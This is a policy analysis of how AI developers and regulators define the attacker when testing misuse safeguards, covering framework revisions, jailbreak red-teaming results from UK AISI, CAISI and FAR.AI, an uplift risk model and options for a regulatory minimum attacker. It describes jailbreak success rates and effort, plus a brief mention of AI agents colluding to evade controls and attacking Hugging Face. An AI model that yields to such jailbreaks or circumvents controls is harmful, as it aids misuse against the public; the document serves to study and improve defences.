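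"Security for misuse risks" means protecting a model from people who might steal it in order to misuse it, not from users who try to jailbreak it. RAND's SL2 is meant to stop a lone professional, who is much weaker than the criminal group in the EU Code, which Google has signed. The "plus" that Google DeepMind's public framework adds to SL2 brings the framework closer to the Code's minimum for protection against theft.

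Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from catastrophic risks in three areas and works from them to the protections a model needs. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls this version significantly more rigorous than the first. Because the company starts from the harm, it can't overlook a disaster merely because it pictured the wrong attacker. But it still has to decide which attackers to consider, since a student with a lucky jailbreak and a funded laboratory might both cause the same outbreak.

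xAI (2026) sorts risky behaviour by its models into abuse potential, concerning propensities such as deceiving users, and dual-use capabilities. Classing jailbreaks under the first makes them sound like a fixed property of the model, as though it had a certain amount of vulnerability whoever was attacking. An earlier version, xAI (2025), set a measurable limit: the model should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted queries. That is at least a tolerated failure rate, though it has the same weaknesses as the Chinese standard's refusal test. For theft, xAI named a "motivated non-state actor", which left out states.

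### Changes between versions

Companies can widen or narrow their definition of an attacker by changing a few words. Anthropic keeps a public log of its changes, which makes such edits easier to follow.

| Date and version | Change | Effect on the attacker | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, Anthropic 2.0 | Dropped protection of less capable models against large-scale and "distillation" attacks, in which someone trains another model on the first one's answers | Narrower for theft | These models had not reached potentially harmful thresholds |
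| March 2025, Anthropic 2.1 | Added a threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes | Wider for defining danger | To clarify which capabilities need stronger safeguards |
| May 2025, Anthropic 2.2 | Excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state | Narrower for theft | Few employees could steal the weights, and jailbreaks were a likelier route to mass misuse |
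| February 2026, Anthropic 3.0 | Separated the company's plans from its advice to the industry | Weaker commitment against the strongest attackers | One company can't control the risk alone |
| April 2026, Google DeepMind 3.1 | Added insiders and well-resourced non-state actors to its security standard for misuse risks | Wider for theft | Part of an effort to match protections to the severity of the risk |
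| May 2026, Anthropic 3.3 | Redefined dangerous help with new weapons | Richer team, but the model must help more | To "better track the threat model of concern" |

The clearest case of a company ruling out an attacker is Anthropic's 2025 decision to exclude insiders from this security standard. Until then, it had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic argued that the danger from known weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It said a universal jailbreak was more likely to lead to that than a theft, and that only a relatively small number of employees might be capable of stealing the weights.

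The argument works if the thief keeps the model private but is weaker if the thief publishes it, because one disloyal employee could then give everyone a copy without safeguards. Two months later, the EU Code required signatories, including Anthropic, to cover insiders in their Security Goals. Anthropic's current policy has no such exclusion in its main text, though the company still builds on the protections it designed under the old standard.

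The change in May 2026 is harder to classify. The earlier definition of dangerous help with new weapons referred to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary. The new one refers to a well-resourced team, which on its own should make the threshold easier to cross, because a richer team needs less from the model. But Anthropic also changed how much help counts. The Next Web points out that a model used to qualify if it could "significantly help" such a team, whereas now it must "functionally substitute" for rare experts. A model that saves a team six months of work without replacing anyone might therefore meet the old standard but not the new one.

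The change made a practical difference within weeks. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but did not place the model over the new threshold. Under the old wording, the same finding would have been a strong reason to say that the model had crossed it. Anthropic still voluntarily applied wider biological safeguards to Mythos 5, and later to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, discusses the new definition in less than a page.

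Two of these changes, one at each company, moved in opposite directions within six weeks, so companies are not steadily lowering their standards. A company can more easily widen the list of thieves, though, because it controls its own buildings and computers but not how inventively the public will use a chat window.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone can read which attackers a company names in its framework and compare versions. They can also read the system cards. Anthropic's include the number of biologists in the planning exercise, the hours they had and the experts' ratings. Readers can then notice a mismatch, such as a test that used only amateurs when the framework addresses funded teams.

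The safeguards are much harder to check. Anthropic promises a public Risk Report every three to six months, covering the threats it considered, the protections in place and its reasons for accepting the remaining risk. It may redact details for reasons including trade secrets, legal duties and public safety. Since July 2026 it has had to disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to explain each one briefly. The company must give the complete report to at least 200 employees, who can complain if the public version is misleading.

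Developers often have good reason to keep the workings of their filters secret, but the case for hiding which attacker they tested against is less clear. Criminals might use an exact budget to work out how much more to spend, but a description such as "a small team with a month and no inside help" would reveal very little and let readers judge whether the test was serious.

Outside reviewers could see more. Under its policy, Anthropic would give them a version of the report redacted only where the law or its legal rights require, and ask them to publish comments within 30 days. The policy requires a review only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits so much that the public can't assess its conclusions. Mythos 5.1 hadn't crossed that threshold. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request a review in other cases.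 A separate review, roughly once a year, checks whether the company followed its procedures but not whether they produced good results, so a company could pass it even if it had chosen the attacker badly.

Regulators receive some information that the public doesn't, including the fuller risk modelling that signatories of the EU Code send to the AI Office. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate documents for their legal duties. OpenAI (2026) published its version, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May to explain how its practices fit the rules in California and the EU, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. The new document has sections on security, model reporting and input from outside experts. Readers therefore have to compare both frameworks and each model's system card to learn which attacker OpenAI assumes.

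Some organisations publish this comparison. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rates companies against 65 weighted criteria, drawn partly from nuclear power, aviation and finance. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gives Anthropic the highest overall grade and ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broader tests and varied outside testers. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all received failing grades. Companies earn higher ratings for good methods and openness, so a high grade doesn't show that a particular attacker would fail.

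Outsiders can also attack the public products. A successful attack shows that a weakness exists, but rarely that the company broke its commitment. Suppose two experts spend six weeks on Fable's biological filters and find a jailbreak that works for three days before Anthropic fixes it. They seem to fit the policy's description of an attacker because they are a relatively small team. But Anthropic could answer that three days doesn't count as "sustainably", and nothing in the policy would settle whether Anthropic was right.

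## How much does the choice of attacker change a test result?

The choice of attacker can decide whether a safeguard passes or fails. In a hypothetical example, a developer tries 200 publicly known jailbreaks on its chatbot, and one works. It also hires specialists, who need an average of 60 working hours to find a universal jailbreak. Three officials then judge the chatbot, each allowing a failure rate of 1%.

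One official looks only at the fixed set of jailbreaks. One success in 200 is 0.5%, so the safeguard passes.

Another official worries about a novice who works ten times more slowly than the specialists and gives up after 20 hours. This novice would need 600 hours on average. If the waiting time is exponential, meaning that the chance of success in the next hour stays the same however long the person has been trying, the chance of success within t hours is

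1 − e^(−t/m)

where m is the average time needed. For the novice this is 1 − e^(−20/600), or about 3.3%, so the safeguard fails.

The last official assumes ten specialists working for three months, a team much like the thieves in the EU Code. At 40 hours a week each for 12 weeks, they have about 4,800 hours in total, which is 80 times the average needed, so they are almost certain to succeed.

The verdicts also depend on the tolerated failure rate, the ε in the definition of robustness.

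| Attacker | Chance of success | Limit of 0.1% | Limit of 1% | Limit of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of 200 jailbreaks | 0.5% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Novice with 20 hours | 3.3% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Ten specialists with 4,800 hours | Nearly 100% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Relaxing the limit from 1% to 5% changes the result only for the novice, and tightening it to 0.1% changes the result only for the fixed set. The safeguard fails against the team at any limit an official would plausibly choose.

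The novice's result depends heavily on how much slower than a specialist the novice is assumed to be. A novice only three times slower would succeed about 10.5% of the time, so the safeguard would fail the test even at the 5% limit, while one a hundred times slower would succeed about 0.3% of the time. The result also depends on the exponential assumption. If nobody can find a universal jailbreak without first spending 30 hours learning how the chatbot behaves, a novice with 20 hours has no chance. The team's result hardly depends on such details. Even if the ten specialists duplicated each other's work, so that only 480 of their hours counted, they would succeed more than 99.9% of the time. All these figures assume that the developer doesn't ban the attackers or improve its filters in the meantime, and that nobody publishes a jailbreak.

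Like the refusal rates in the Chinese standard, the 0.5% figure is for a single attempt. Someone who tries 20 of the 200 jailbreaks has a 10% chance of success, so the safeguard stays within the 1% limit only if the attacker tries once or twice.

### Attackers who copy

*Security Stress Test*, by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports a much larger gap in a real model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, refused every harmful request that testers made directly, but low-skill attackers using jailbreaks succeeded 98 to 100% of the time in every area tested. One public jailbreak, developed for the previous model, worked without any changes.

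The US government's testing body, CAISI, had already compared Chinese and American models using publicly known jailbreaks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models lag behind American ones in areas including security. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (V3.1, R1 and R1-0528) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. With public jailbreaks, the DeepSeek models gave harmful answers in 95 to 100% of tests and the American models in 5 to 12%, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. All these models are now more than a year old.

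The attacker in this test can find a jailbreak and paste it in, but doesn't invent one or adapt it after a refusal. Such an attacker is easy to resist, so the DeepSeek result is strong evidence of weak safeguards. The American result is weaker evidence of good safeguards, because the test doesn't measure what a more inventive attacker could achieve.

The comparison may also mix two kinds of attacker access. TechRepublic reports that CAISI ran the models from local copies of the weights, but the weights of GPT-5 and Opus 4 aren't public, so CAISI presumably reached those models through their developers' services. If so, some of the American models may have had filters around them that the DeepSeek models lacked. The comparison would still be fair for someone choosing between a downloaded model and a commercial service, but it wouldn't isolate how well each company had trained its model to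 refuse.

OpenAI publishes the weights of gpt-oss, so an attacker can train the model to stop refusing requests. The low figure for the American models is little guide to what that attacker could get from gpt-oss.

### Attackers who invent

The testers at Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) are far stronger attackers than CAISI's, who copies existing attacks. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says the testers had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested. Every system would therefore fail a pass/fail test against them, so it is more informative to measure how long they needed to find the jailbreak.

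UK AISI compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier system, while breaking the later one took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times the effort, and required a new universal jailbreak. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well, so a test that recorded only whether the experts succeeded would not have shown the improvement.

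These times can replace the invented 60 hours in the first example. A novice ten times slower than the expert, with 20 hours available, would almost certainly defeat the weaker system and have about a one-in-four chance against the stronger one. These estimates are rough because each time comes from a single exercise and may be far from the average. UK AISI says it expects a novice to take far longer than an expert to develop a similar attack, but gives no ratio.

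The time a jailbreak takes also depends on what the attacker wants and which company's model they choose. UK AISI often found it much easier to get answers to harmful requests outside biology, because some companies aim their extra filters at biological misuse. A company that reports results only for its best-defended subject could therefore mislead readers about the rest. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, says that jailbreaking the latest models might take about 30 minutes for one provider and five hours for another.

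More recent tests have focused on hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports that UK AISI needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak for that model's cyber safeguards. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI provided, including in longer tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration error prevented UK AISI from checking the final version. According to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's system card, UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for the later GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the attacks UK AISI reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

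### One model, four attackers

Several groups tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, in different ways. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, used a set of benign and dangerous biology questions, apparently without disguising them. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says the best models refuse over 90% of the high-risk questions. OpenAI used its own set of cyber jailbreaks to compare Sol with its successor, Astra.

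FAR.AI built an automated toolkit that combines known jailbreak methods. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe testing 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, including biology and hacking. They deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers.

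| Who tested GPT-5.6 Sol | What the attacker does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Asks high-risk biology questions | The model refused 66% |
| OpenAI | Uses a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks | The model refused 59% |
| Timm and colleagues | Tries 1,500 combinations of known methods without adapting them | No universal jailbreak |
| UK AISI | Assigns experts to develop new attacks | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round before launch |

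On its own, the third row suggests that the model is very secure, while the fourth suggests the opposite. Some of that difference may come from fixes OpenAI made before release, since UK AISI tested earlier versions. But GPT-5.5 shows the same pattern. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for it either, although UK AISI had found one in six hours.

The weaker attackers in the first two rows seem to do better than the attacker in the third, mostly because their goals differ. SecureBio and OpenAI counted individual answers, while Timm and colleagues counted only methods that work on most requests. OpenAI's fixed set also seems to measure how well the model refuses without the separate filters that a customer would encounter.

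In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI gives a reason for caring more about universal jailbreaks. It argues that serious hacking with a model takes dozens to hundreds of steps, so an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each step will struggle. If each step succeeded nine times in ten, the chance of completing 100 steps without a refusal would be 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. An attacker who can retry refused steps will do much better, but a 41% failure rate on single requests still needn't mean that 41% of attacks succeed. OpenAI's argument is weaker for harms that one or two answers could enable.

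The system card also describes the cyber attackers OpenAI has in mind. OpenAI's safeguards should deny significant help to groups such as medium-sized states and criminal organisations planning three kinds of catastrophic attack. They should also prevent widespread attacks on poorly protected targets by "moderately skilled, low-resourced individuals and small groups". UK AISI's experts are probably better at jailbreaks than most of these low-resourced attackers, though perhaps not better than a state's specialists.

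Expert choice made a large difference even within FAR.AI's toolkit. For xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random combinations (about 6%) were universal jailbreaks, against 385 of the 500 that experts had guided (77%). For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, expert guidance raised the share from about 2% to 46%. Timm and colleagues found that the two methods gave closely matching results about where these two models were weakest. So a cheap test with an unskilled attacker may be good enough to rank models, even if it badly underestimates how easily an expert could defeat them.

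An automated attacker that adapts gives another result. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, used one AI model to attack two of Anthropic's, and the attacking model refined its own attempts without a human expert. Fixed methods of disguising a request almost always failed. The strongest adaptive method succeeded on 11.5% of the harmful tasks against Opus 4.8 and on at most 6.1% against Fable 5. Timm and colleagues had found no universal jailbreak for either model. Both findings can be true, since an attacker who succeeds on 6% of tasks is far below the 75% needed for a universal jailbreak but may still get the one answer they wanted.

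### From testers' hours to expected harm

A developer can't decide whether to release a model just from knowing that an expert needs seven hours to get past its safeguards. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, UK AISI presents the safety case by Clymer and colleagues as one way to use such a result in that decision. The safety case centres on an "uplift model", which converts the effort of getting past the safeguards into an estimate of the harm that the assistant adds.

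The developer begins with a set of harmful requests that represent one path to a disaster. Each member of the red team tries to get them answered, and the developer plots the number of answers against the time that person spent evading the safeguards. The developer then combines and extends these curves to get E(r), the time an attacker would need to spend on evasion to get r requests answered.

Clymer and colleagues then estimate the expected harm per year as

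R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of attempts a year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time t on it. The integral is the average chance of success across patient and impatient attackers. The developer calculates R without the assistant and again with the assistant and its safeguards. The difference is the uplift, which has to stay below the threshold T.

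The safeguards affect p(t) by slowing people down. If a novice could make Q requests a day to an unprotected assistant, r requests would take r/Q days, and the safeguards add E(r) to that:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

The attacker reaches the same chance of success, only later, and some attackers give up before then.

A red team can measure this delay, but how much the delay helps depends heavily on the attackers' patience, which a red team can't measure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the safeguards add 60 days to an attempt and that the time attackers persist is exponentially distributed with a mean of 60 days. The safeguards then prevent 1 − e^(−60/60), or 63%, of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. If attackers persist for 600 days on average, the same safeguards prevent fewer than 10%. The same is true if attackers persist for 60 days on average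 but evade the safeguards ten times faster.

UK AISI took seven hours to find a universal jailbreak, so a novice ten times slower would need 70 hours, or about nine working days. In this model, if the jailbreak then worked on every later request, the delay would prevent only about 14% of attempts by people who persist for 60 working days on average. This is why Clymer and colleagues rely so much on daily retraining, which can force the attacker to search for a new jailbreak.

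The result also depends on less visible assumptions about the attacker. Clymer and colleagues assume that attempts are independent and that their number stays the same from year to year. They also assume that novices make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, and that the assistant changes only the time an attempt takes. They admit that some of these assumptions are false but say that a developer can choose cautious values. Independence is probably the hardest assumption to defend, because attackers share jailbreaks.

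Clymer and colleagues deal with that case by simulating the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. In their example, the risk takes three months to rise above T, so a developer that responds within one month is in time. But this depends on attackers being slow. Novices need months to complete an attempt, whereas a trained group with a laboratory might need only a few answers and could finish before the developer reacted. Clymer and colleagues say one month would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such fast threats for future work.

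They call their uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They warn that making every assumption pessimistic to compensate would raise false alarms and burden companies for little benefit. The model is still useful because a developer who uses it must write down how many attackers to expect and how patient they are. Someone who disagrees can change those numbers and check whether the risk is still below T.

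### How real attackers may differ

None of these tests observed people who wanted to cause harm. In the safety case, the estimates of the number of attempts and the attackers' patience come from surveys of experts, who have few disasters to learn from. The "ten times slower" figure for novices in the examples above is also a guess, and none of the measurements of expert time included a matching group of novices.

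The testers also had advantages that an outsider would lack. In an earlier project on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes, its internal rules on biological misuse, and versions of the model with some protections removed. UK AISI could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor users, and OpenAI switched off some protections so that the testers could examine others separately. An attacker without this help would presumably need longer, but real attackers may have more accounts and more time than a red team.

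An attack that succeeds in a test wouldn't necessarily cause harm in practice. UK AISI cautions that its measure of compliance doesn't show whether an answer is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

Real attackers can also choose their target. FAR.AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that finding a universal jailbreak with its toolkit costs about $58 for Grok 4.5 and more than $14,000 for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists at all. These figures measure how hard a jailbreak is to find by random search, not what anyone would pay for one. A person who gives up on Fable can try Grok, so if both models are capable enough to help, Fable's safeguards may do little to reduce total harm. The safety case for a single assistant covers only the harm that assistant adds, so a developer could satisfy it while the same attackers succeeded with a competitor's model.

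## Should rules fix the attacker?

The choice of attacker can decide whether a safeguard passes a test, which is an obvious reason not to leave that choice to developers. A law could set a minimum attacker for misuse, as the EU Code of Practice does for the theft of model weights, and let developers plan for a stronger one. Few people seem to have argued for or against exactly this. Most of the relevant views come from comments on NIST's AI 800-1, a voluntary draft, and from papers on how to run red teams, so some of them apply only indirectly to a binding minimum.

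### The case for a minimum

If red teams all tested against the same specified attacker, people could compare their results. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) cites research that found red-teaming of generative AI to be fragmented, with limited threat modelling and inconsistent measures of success. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) contrasts AI red-teaming with ordinary cybersecurity, where red teams model the goals, resources and methods of particular threat actors. AI red teams often attack only the model, ignore easier routes to the same harm, or make assumptions about attackers without evidence about real ones.

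Benchmarks already test different systems against the same attacker. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) describes an earlier version that tested each system with ordinary and adversarial prompts, using the same hazards and grading criteria for both. The "Resilience Gap" is the drop in safety from the ordinary prompts to the adversarial ones. A model that answers every dangerous question without a jailbreak would have no gap, so readers also need the score on ordinary prompts.

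A minimum would also stop developers from passing by choosing a weak attacker. In comments on NIST's first draft, the Center for Democracy & Technology and Data & Society, two American non-profits, warned that a badly run red-teaming exercise may be uninformative or even a form of "security theater". They argued that misuse depends on which malicious people have access to a model, what they want, and what resources and information they already have. They therefore wanted developers to teach red teams the common ways around safeguards. Their advice was about testers, but rules could also use it to set a minimum for attacker knowledge, by assuming that the attacker knows whatever is public.

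Timm and colleagues have come closest to writing a minimum. They think it is hard to define how robust a safeguard should be, because attackers vary and look for the weakest point. They find it much easier to define a minimum, which is that a model should resist readily accessible attacks that other companies' defences already stop. Their "Minimal Standard" uses 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, which testers can combine in more than 100 million ways. To meet it, a developer needs reasonable safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered jailbreak of this kind reliably produces usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks.

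This is a low bar, since it leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's answers. Timm and colleagues say that meeting it doesn't make a model secure, but that failing it shows a weakness the developer could have prevented with publicly described methods. Some companies would surely treat such a minimum as all they had to do, but those that now test against a weaker attacker would have to improve.

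Fixing the attacker in rules would also give auditors something to check. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) asked experts from industry, government and civil society which projects would do most for AI security. Specifications for top-tier red-teaming, calibrated to particular adversaries, came second for cost-effectiveness. The paper also recommends that standards contain measurable requirements, because organisations will interpret vague ones differently. Three of its twelve authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming and audits and could profit from these recommendations. The paper discloses this, and independent reviewers looked for signs of bias.

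Checking could be expensive, though. Suppose a law allowed no more than 5% of teams matching the minimum attacker to get past a safeguard. If n independent teams try and all fail, an auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5% only if

0.95^n ≤ 0.05

which requires 59 teams. A limit of 1% would require 299. If each team had four people and one month, 59 teams would need nearly 20 years of work in total.

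In *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2024), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, recommends "adversary simulation", in which a red team realistically imitates well-resourced, persistent and highly motivated attackers. It cites a RAND exercise in which 14 teams of three planned biological attacks, some with a language model and others with only the internet. If 14 teams attacked a safeguard and all failed, the attackers' true success rate could still be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence.

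Ee and colleagues acknowledge the cost and suggest reserving such exercises for threats that could plausibly be catastrophic. A regulator could also learn more from each team by recording how long it took to succeed, as UK AISI does. It could then set a minimum time instead of a maximum failure rate.

Fixed requirements have precedents. Nuclear regulators prescribe a "design basis threat" that plants must be able to withstand, and under the Common Criteria, accredited laboratories evaluate computer products against defined security requirements. However, *SoK: Failure Modes in Common Criteria Product Evaluation* (2026) lists critical vulnerabilities that researchers found in products certified at high levels.

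### Rules that go out of date

Threats and models change faster than most laws. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that best practices for AI safeguards can change each year and that most government agencies lack the expertise to identify new ones. Ee and colleagues warn that rigid evaluation methods may quickly become obsolete. They recommend that guidelines specify the outcomes evaluators should look for and that developers keep updating their threat models.

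The list of possible attackers changes too. The Institute for Security and Technology (2025), commenting on NIST's second draft, asked NIST to treat an AI model as a possible insider threat, because autonomous agents might depart from their intended task or even collude with other agents to get around controls. The institute called this an emerging and underdeveloped area of research. Sixteen months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The institute also wanted developers to study misuse that had escaped detection and revise their defences, which a company can do much faster than a legislature can amend a law.

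How quickly a minimum goes out of date depends on what it specifies. A list of jailbreak techniques may be out of date within months, and Timm and colleagues plan to revise theirs periodically. A minimum defined by people, time and money should last longer. For example, a chemist with a month and $10,000 can use whatever tools are available at the time, so the minimum becomes harder to meet as tools improve, even if the text stays the same.

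A rule written for novices could also become much harder to meet than legislators intended. If a cheap AI agent could do an expert's month of jailbreaking in an afternoon, the rule would in effect require safeguards that stop experts. That may be the right requirement by then, since real novices would have the same agent, but someone should decide it deliberately. Even a minimum based on resources therefore needs regular review.

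### What an attacker could learn from the rule

Developers can optimise for a published standard, and attackers can study it. The Frontier Model Forum (2024), an industry-supported body, told NIST that publishing the details of evaluations could help malicious people bypass protections. The published material could also end up in training data and make later tests less useful. The Forum suggested publishing only some of the prompts, so that outsiders could check the method without seeing them all.

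This is a good argument for keeping test questions secret but a weaker one against publishing a description of the attacker. A developer can train a model to refuse 500 known questions but can't train it against "three chemists with a month" in the same way, because the chemists may try anything. Attackers might learn from the rule that two months could be enough, but that would hardly tell them how to get past the safeguard.

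Detailed threat profiles are riskier because they may describe a route to serious harm. In comments on the first draft, Schuett, Williams and colleagues at GovAI warned that such profiles could endanger public safety if developers published them in a complete safety case. They recommended producing several versions for different audiences. They also asked developers to check their profiles against evidence, such as misuse observed after release and studies of how much a model helps people.

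CDT (2025), commenting on the second draft, agreed that accurate profiles may require sensitive information that developers can't safely share with outsiders. But it objected to developers relying only on their own experts, who have a strong interest in the result. CDT also wanted help from social scientists, who are well suited to study how malicious people are likely to behave. The Frontier Model Forum put more weight on biologists with laboratory experience, who can judge whether an attack is feasible. A realistic profile needs both kinds of expertise, because it should describe an attack that someone would want to attempt and could carry out.

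A rule could avoid most of the danger by publishing the attacker's skills and resources but not the steps of the attack. The EU Code already does this for thieves by publishing the team size and budget they are assumed to have.

### Attackers that companies can't imitate

A private company may be unable to simulate a state attacker. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that governments have to be involved in testing safeguards because much of the knowledge about weapons of mass destruction is classified. Ee and colleagues suggest that developers may need to work with the agencies that have this expertise. Gekker and colleagues say that AI companies face threats from states that no company can deal with alone, and they call for governments to share classified intelligence with the companies.

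These are strong reasons not to make every developer imitate a foreign intelligence service. Rules could still set a lower minimum, because a company doesn't need secret information to hire a chemist and a jailbreak specialist.

Other critics worry that the requirements will be unrealistic. The trade association SIIA cautioned NIST that overly broad or unrealistic expectations could hold back innovation or expose companies to undue legal risk. A minimum set too high could do this. By October 2025, UK AISI's experts had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested, so a law requiring safeguards to stop such experts indefinitely would have banned all those systems. The minimum has to exclude poor safeguards while remaining achievable for good ones.

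### One attacker for hosted and open models

Filters and user bans protect a hosted model but not one whose weights are public. CDT and Data & Society noted that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the training data seem harmless, and that research on safeguards that survive modification was at an early stage. A rule that sets a single minimum attacker who can fine-tune the weights could therefore amount to a ban on releasing capable open models. If the minimum attacker had only a chat window, testing would leave out the easiest attack on an open model.

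Several commenters complained that NIST's first draft paid too little attention to this difference. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, asked NIST to tailor its guidance to both kinds of model in its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). The AI Alliance, which supports open AI development, also wanted NIST to address both. A research fellow at the Mercatus Center (2024), writing in a personal capacity, criticized the draft for treating open-source AI as "something of an inconvenient afterthought".

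TechFreedom (2024), another think tank, went further, saying that some of NIST's practices arguably don't apply to open models at all. It objected to NIST expecting developers of open models to add safeguards even if other technologies posed comparable risks. Scholars at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) wanted the open release of models to continue unless there was evidence of marginal risk.

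Schuett and colleagues also wanted open models to be treated differently, but they were more cautious about releasing the most capable ones. They recommended that developers consider alternatives to publishing the weights, assess the risks more extensively beforehand, and not publish models more capable than all existing ones.

A rule could accommodate much of this disagreement by using the same attacker for both kinds of model, with whatever access the release allows. For an open model, the test would be whether the attacker could do substantially more harm with the weights than with existing tools. A weak open model could pass without any safeguards, but a very capable one might fail whatever its developer did, and people who value open release would probably still object to that. They disagree with GovAI partly about how much risk to accept for the benefits of openness, and a rule can't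 settle that question by specifying an attacker.

Specialised biology models raise a different problem. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) explained that red teams usually test whether a chatbot can give non-experts dangerous information that experts already have. They may need to test whether a biology model can produce dangerous information that nobody had before, such as the design of a new virus. A minimum attacker with no scientific training would be a poor choice for this test, because that person may be unable to use the design or even recognise it. The test could also create something dangerous, so the center recommended safer substitutes, such as asking the model to design a harmless pathogen.

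### Four designs

| Design | Who decides | Updates | How a company could evade it | Closest existing text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory minimum attacker | The legislature, or a regulator it authorises | A new law or regulation | Hire testers who match the description only on paper | The EU Code's minimum thief, though the Code is voluntary and the minimum doesn't cover misuse |
| Tiers that rise with capability | A regulator sets the tiers; tests or computing power determine each model's tier | The regulator moves the thresholds or adds attackers | Underestimate the model so that it falls into a lower tier | Google DeepMind's security levels, for theft |
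| Confidential government profiles | A government agency | New profiles as intelligence changes | Interpret the profile narrowly where the public can't see | The offer of threat profiles in Appendix D of NIST's draft |
| Duty to disclose and justify | The developer | The developer revises its own assumptions | Choose a convenient attacker, use vague wording or redact the details | The reports that signatories of the EU Code send to the AI Office |

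A statute might define the minimum attacker as a team of two people with master's degrees in a relevant science and one experienced jailbreaker. The team would have 50 accounts, 30 days and $20,000, and would know everything public about the safeguards. These numbers are invented, but a developer could hire such a team and an auditor could check its qualifications.

The auditor would have more trouble checking whether the team tried hard. A company could hire people with the right degrees but little talent for the work, or pay them the same whether or not they succeeded. The obvious remedy is to let someone else choose the testers. Ee and colleagues recommend giving outside evaluators the authority to decide the scope and methods of their tests, and want NIST to set minimum resources for them.

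Tiers would spare small developers from preparing for attackers who have little use for their models. Schuett and colleagues suggest that developers of less capable models could write fewer and less detailed threat profiles, while those whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train would have to do more. They call computing power a good but imperfect proxy for capability. It is easy to measure, but a developer could stay just below the threshold, and a smaller model trained on biological data might be more dangerous than its size suggests. Capability tests are more direct, but a company that wants a low tier has a reason not to test thoroughly.

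Google DeepMind has used tiered security levels to address theft. A version of its framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommended security level 2 for models that could help with certain weapons, level 3 for models that could accelerate AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate it. Google DeepMind chose these levels partly by weighing the harm to innovation, and it said the whole field would have to adopt level 4. A regulator would probably face the same pressures.

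For misuse, each higher tier should also include the attackers in the tiers below it, because a novice may be better at jailbreaks than a state's scientists.

Confidential profiles would suit attackers about whom governments know much more than companies do. An agency could revise the profiles whenever its intelligence changed, without waiting for a legislature. But the agency would need people who understood AI safeguards as well as weapons. It might also specify a weak attacker to protect a favored domestic company, and the public couldn't tell. An American agency would also be unlikely to send secret profiles to a Chinese developer, even though attackers in America could download that developer's model.

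Requiring developers to disclose and justify the attacker they assume would be the easiest option to introduce, because several laws already require developers to publish frameworks, and Illinois will require audits of compliance. It would also adapt fastest. But a company could give a well-written justification for considering only novice attackers. CDT warned NIST that vague documentation often fails its purpose and that documentation should take a form that suits its users. An outside reviewer would need a statement of the attacker's knowledge, access, resources and goal, along with the same details for the red team.

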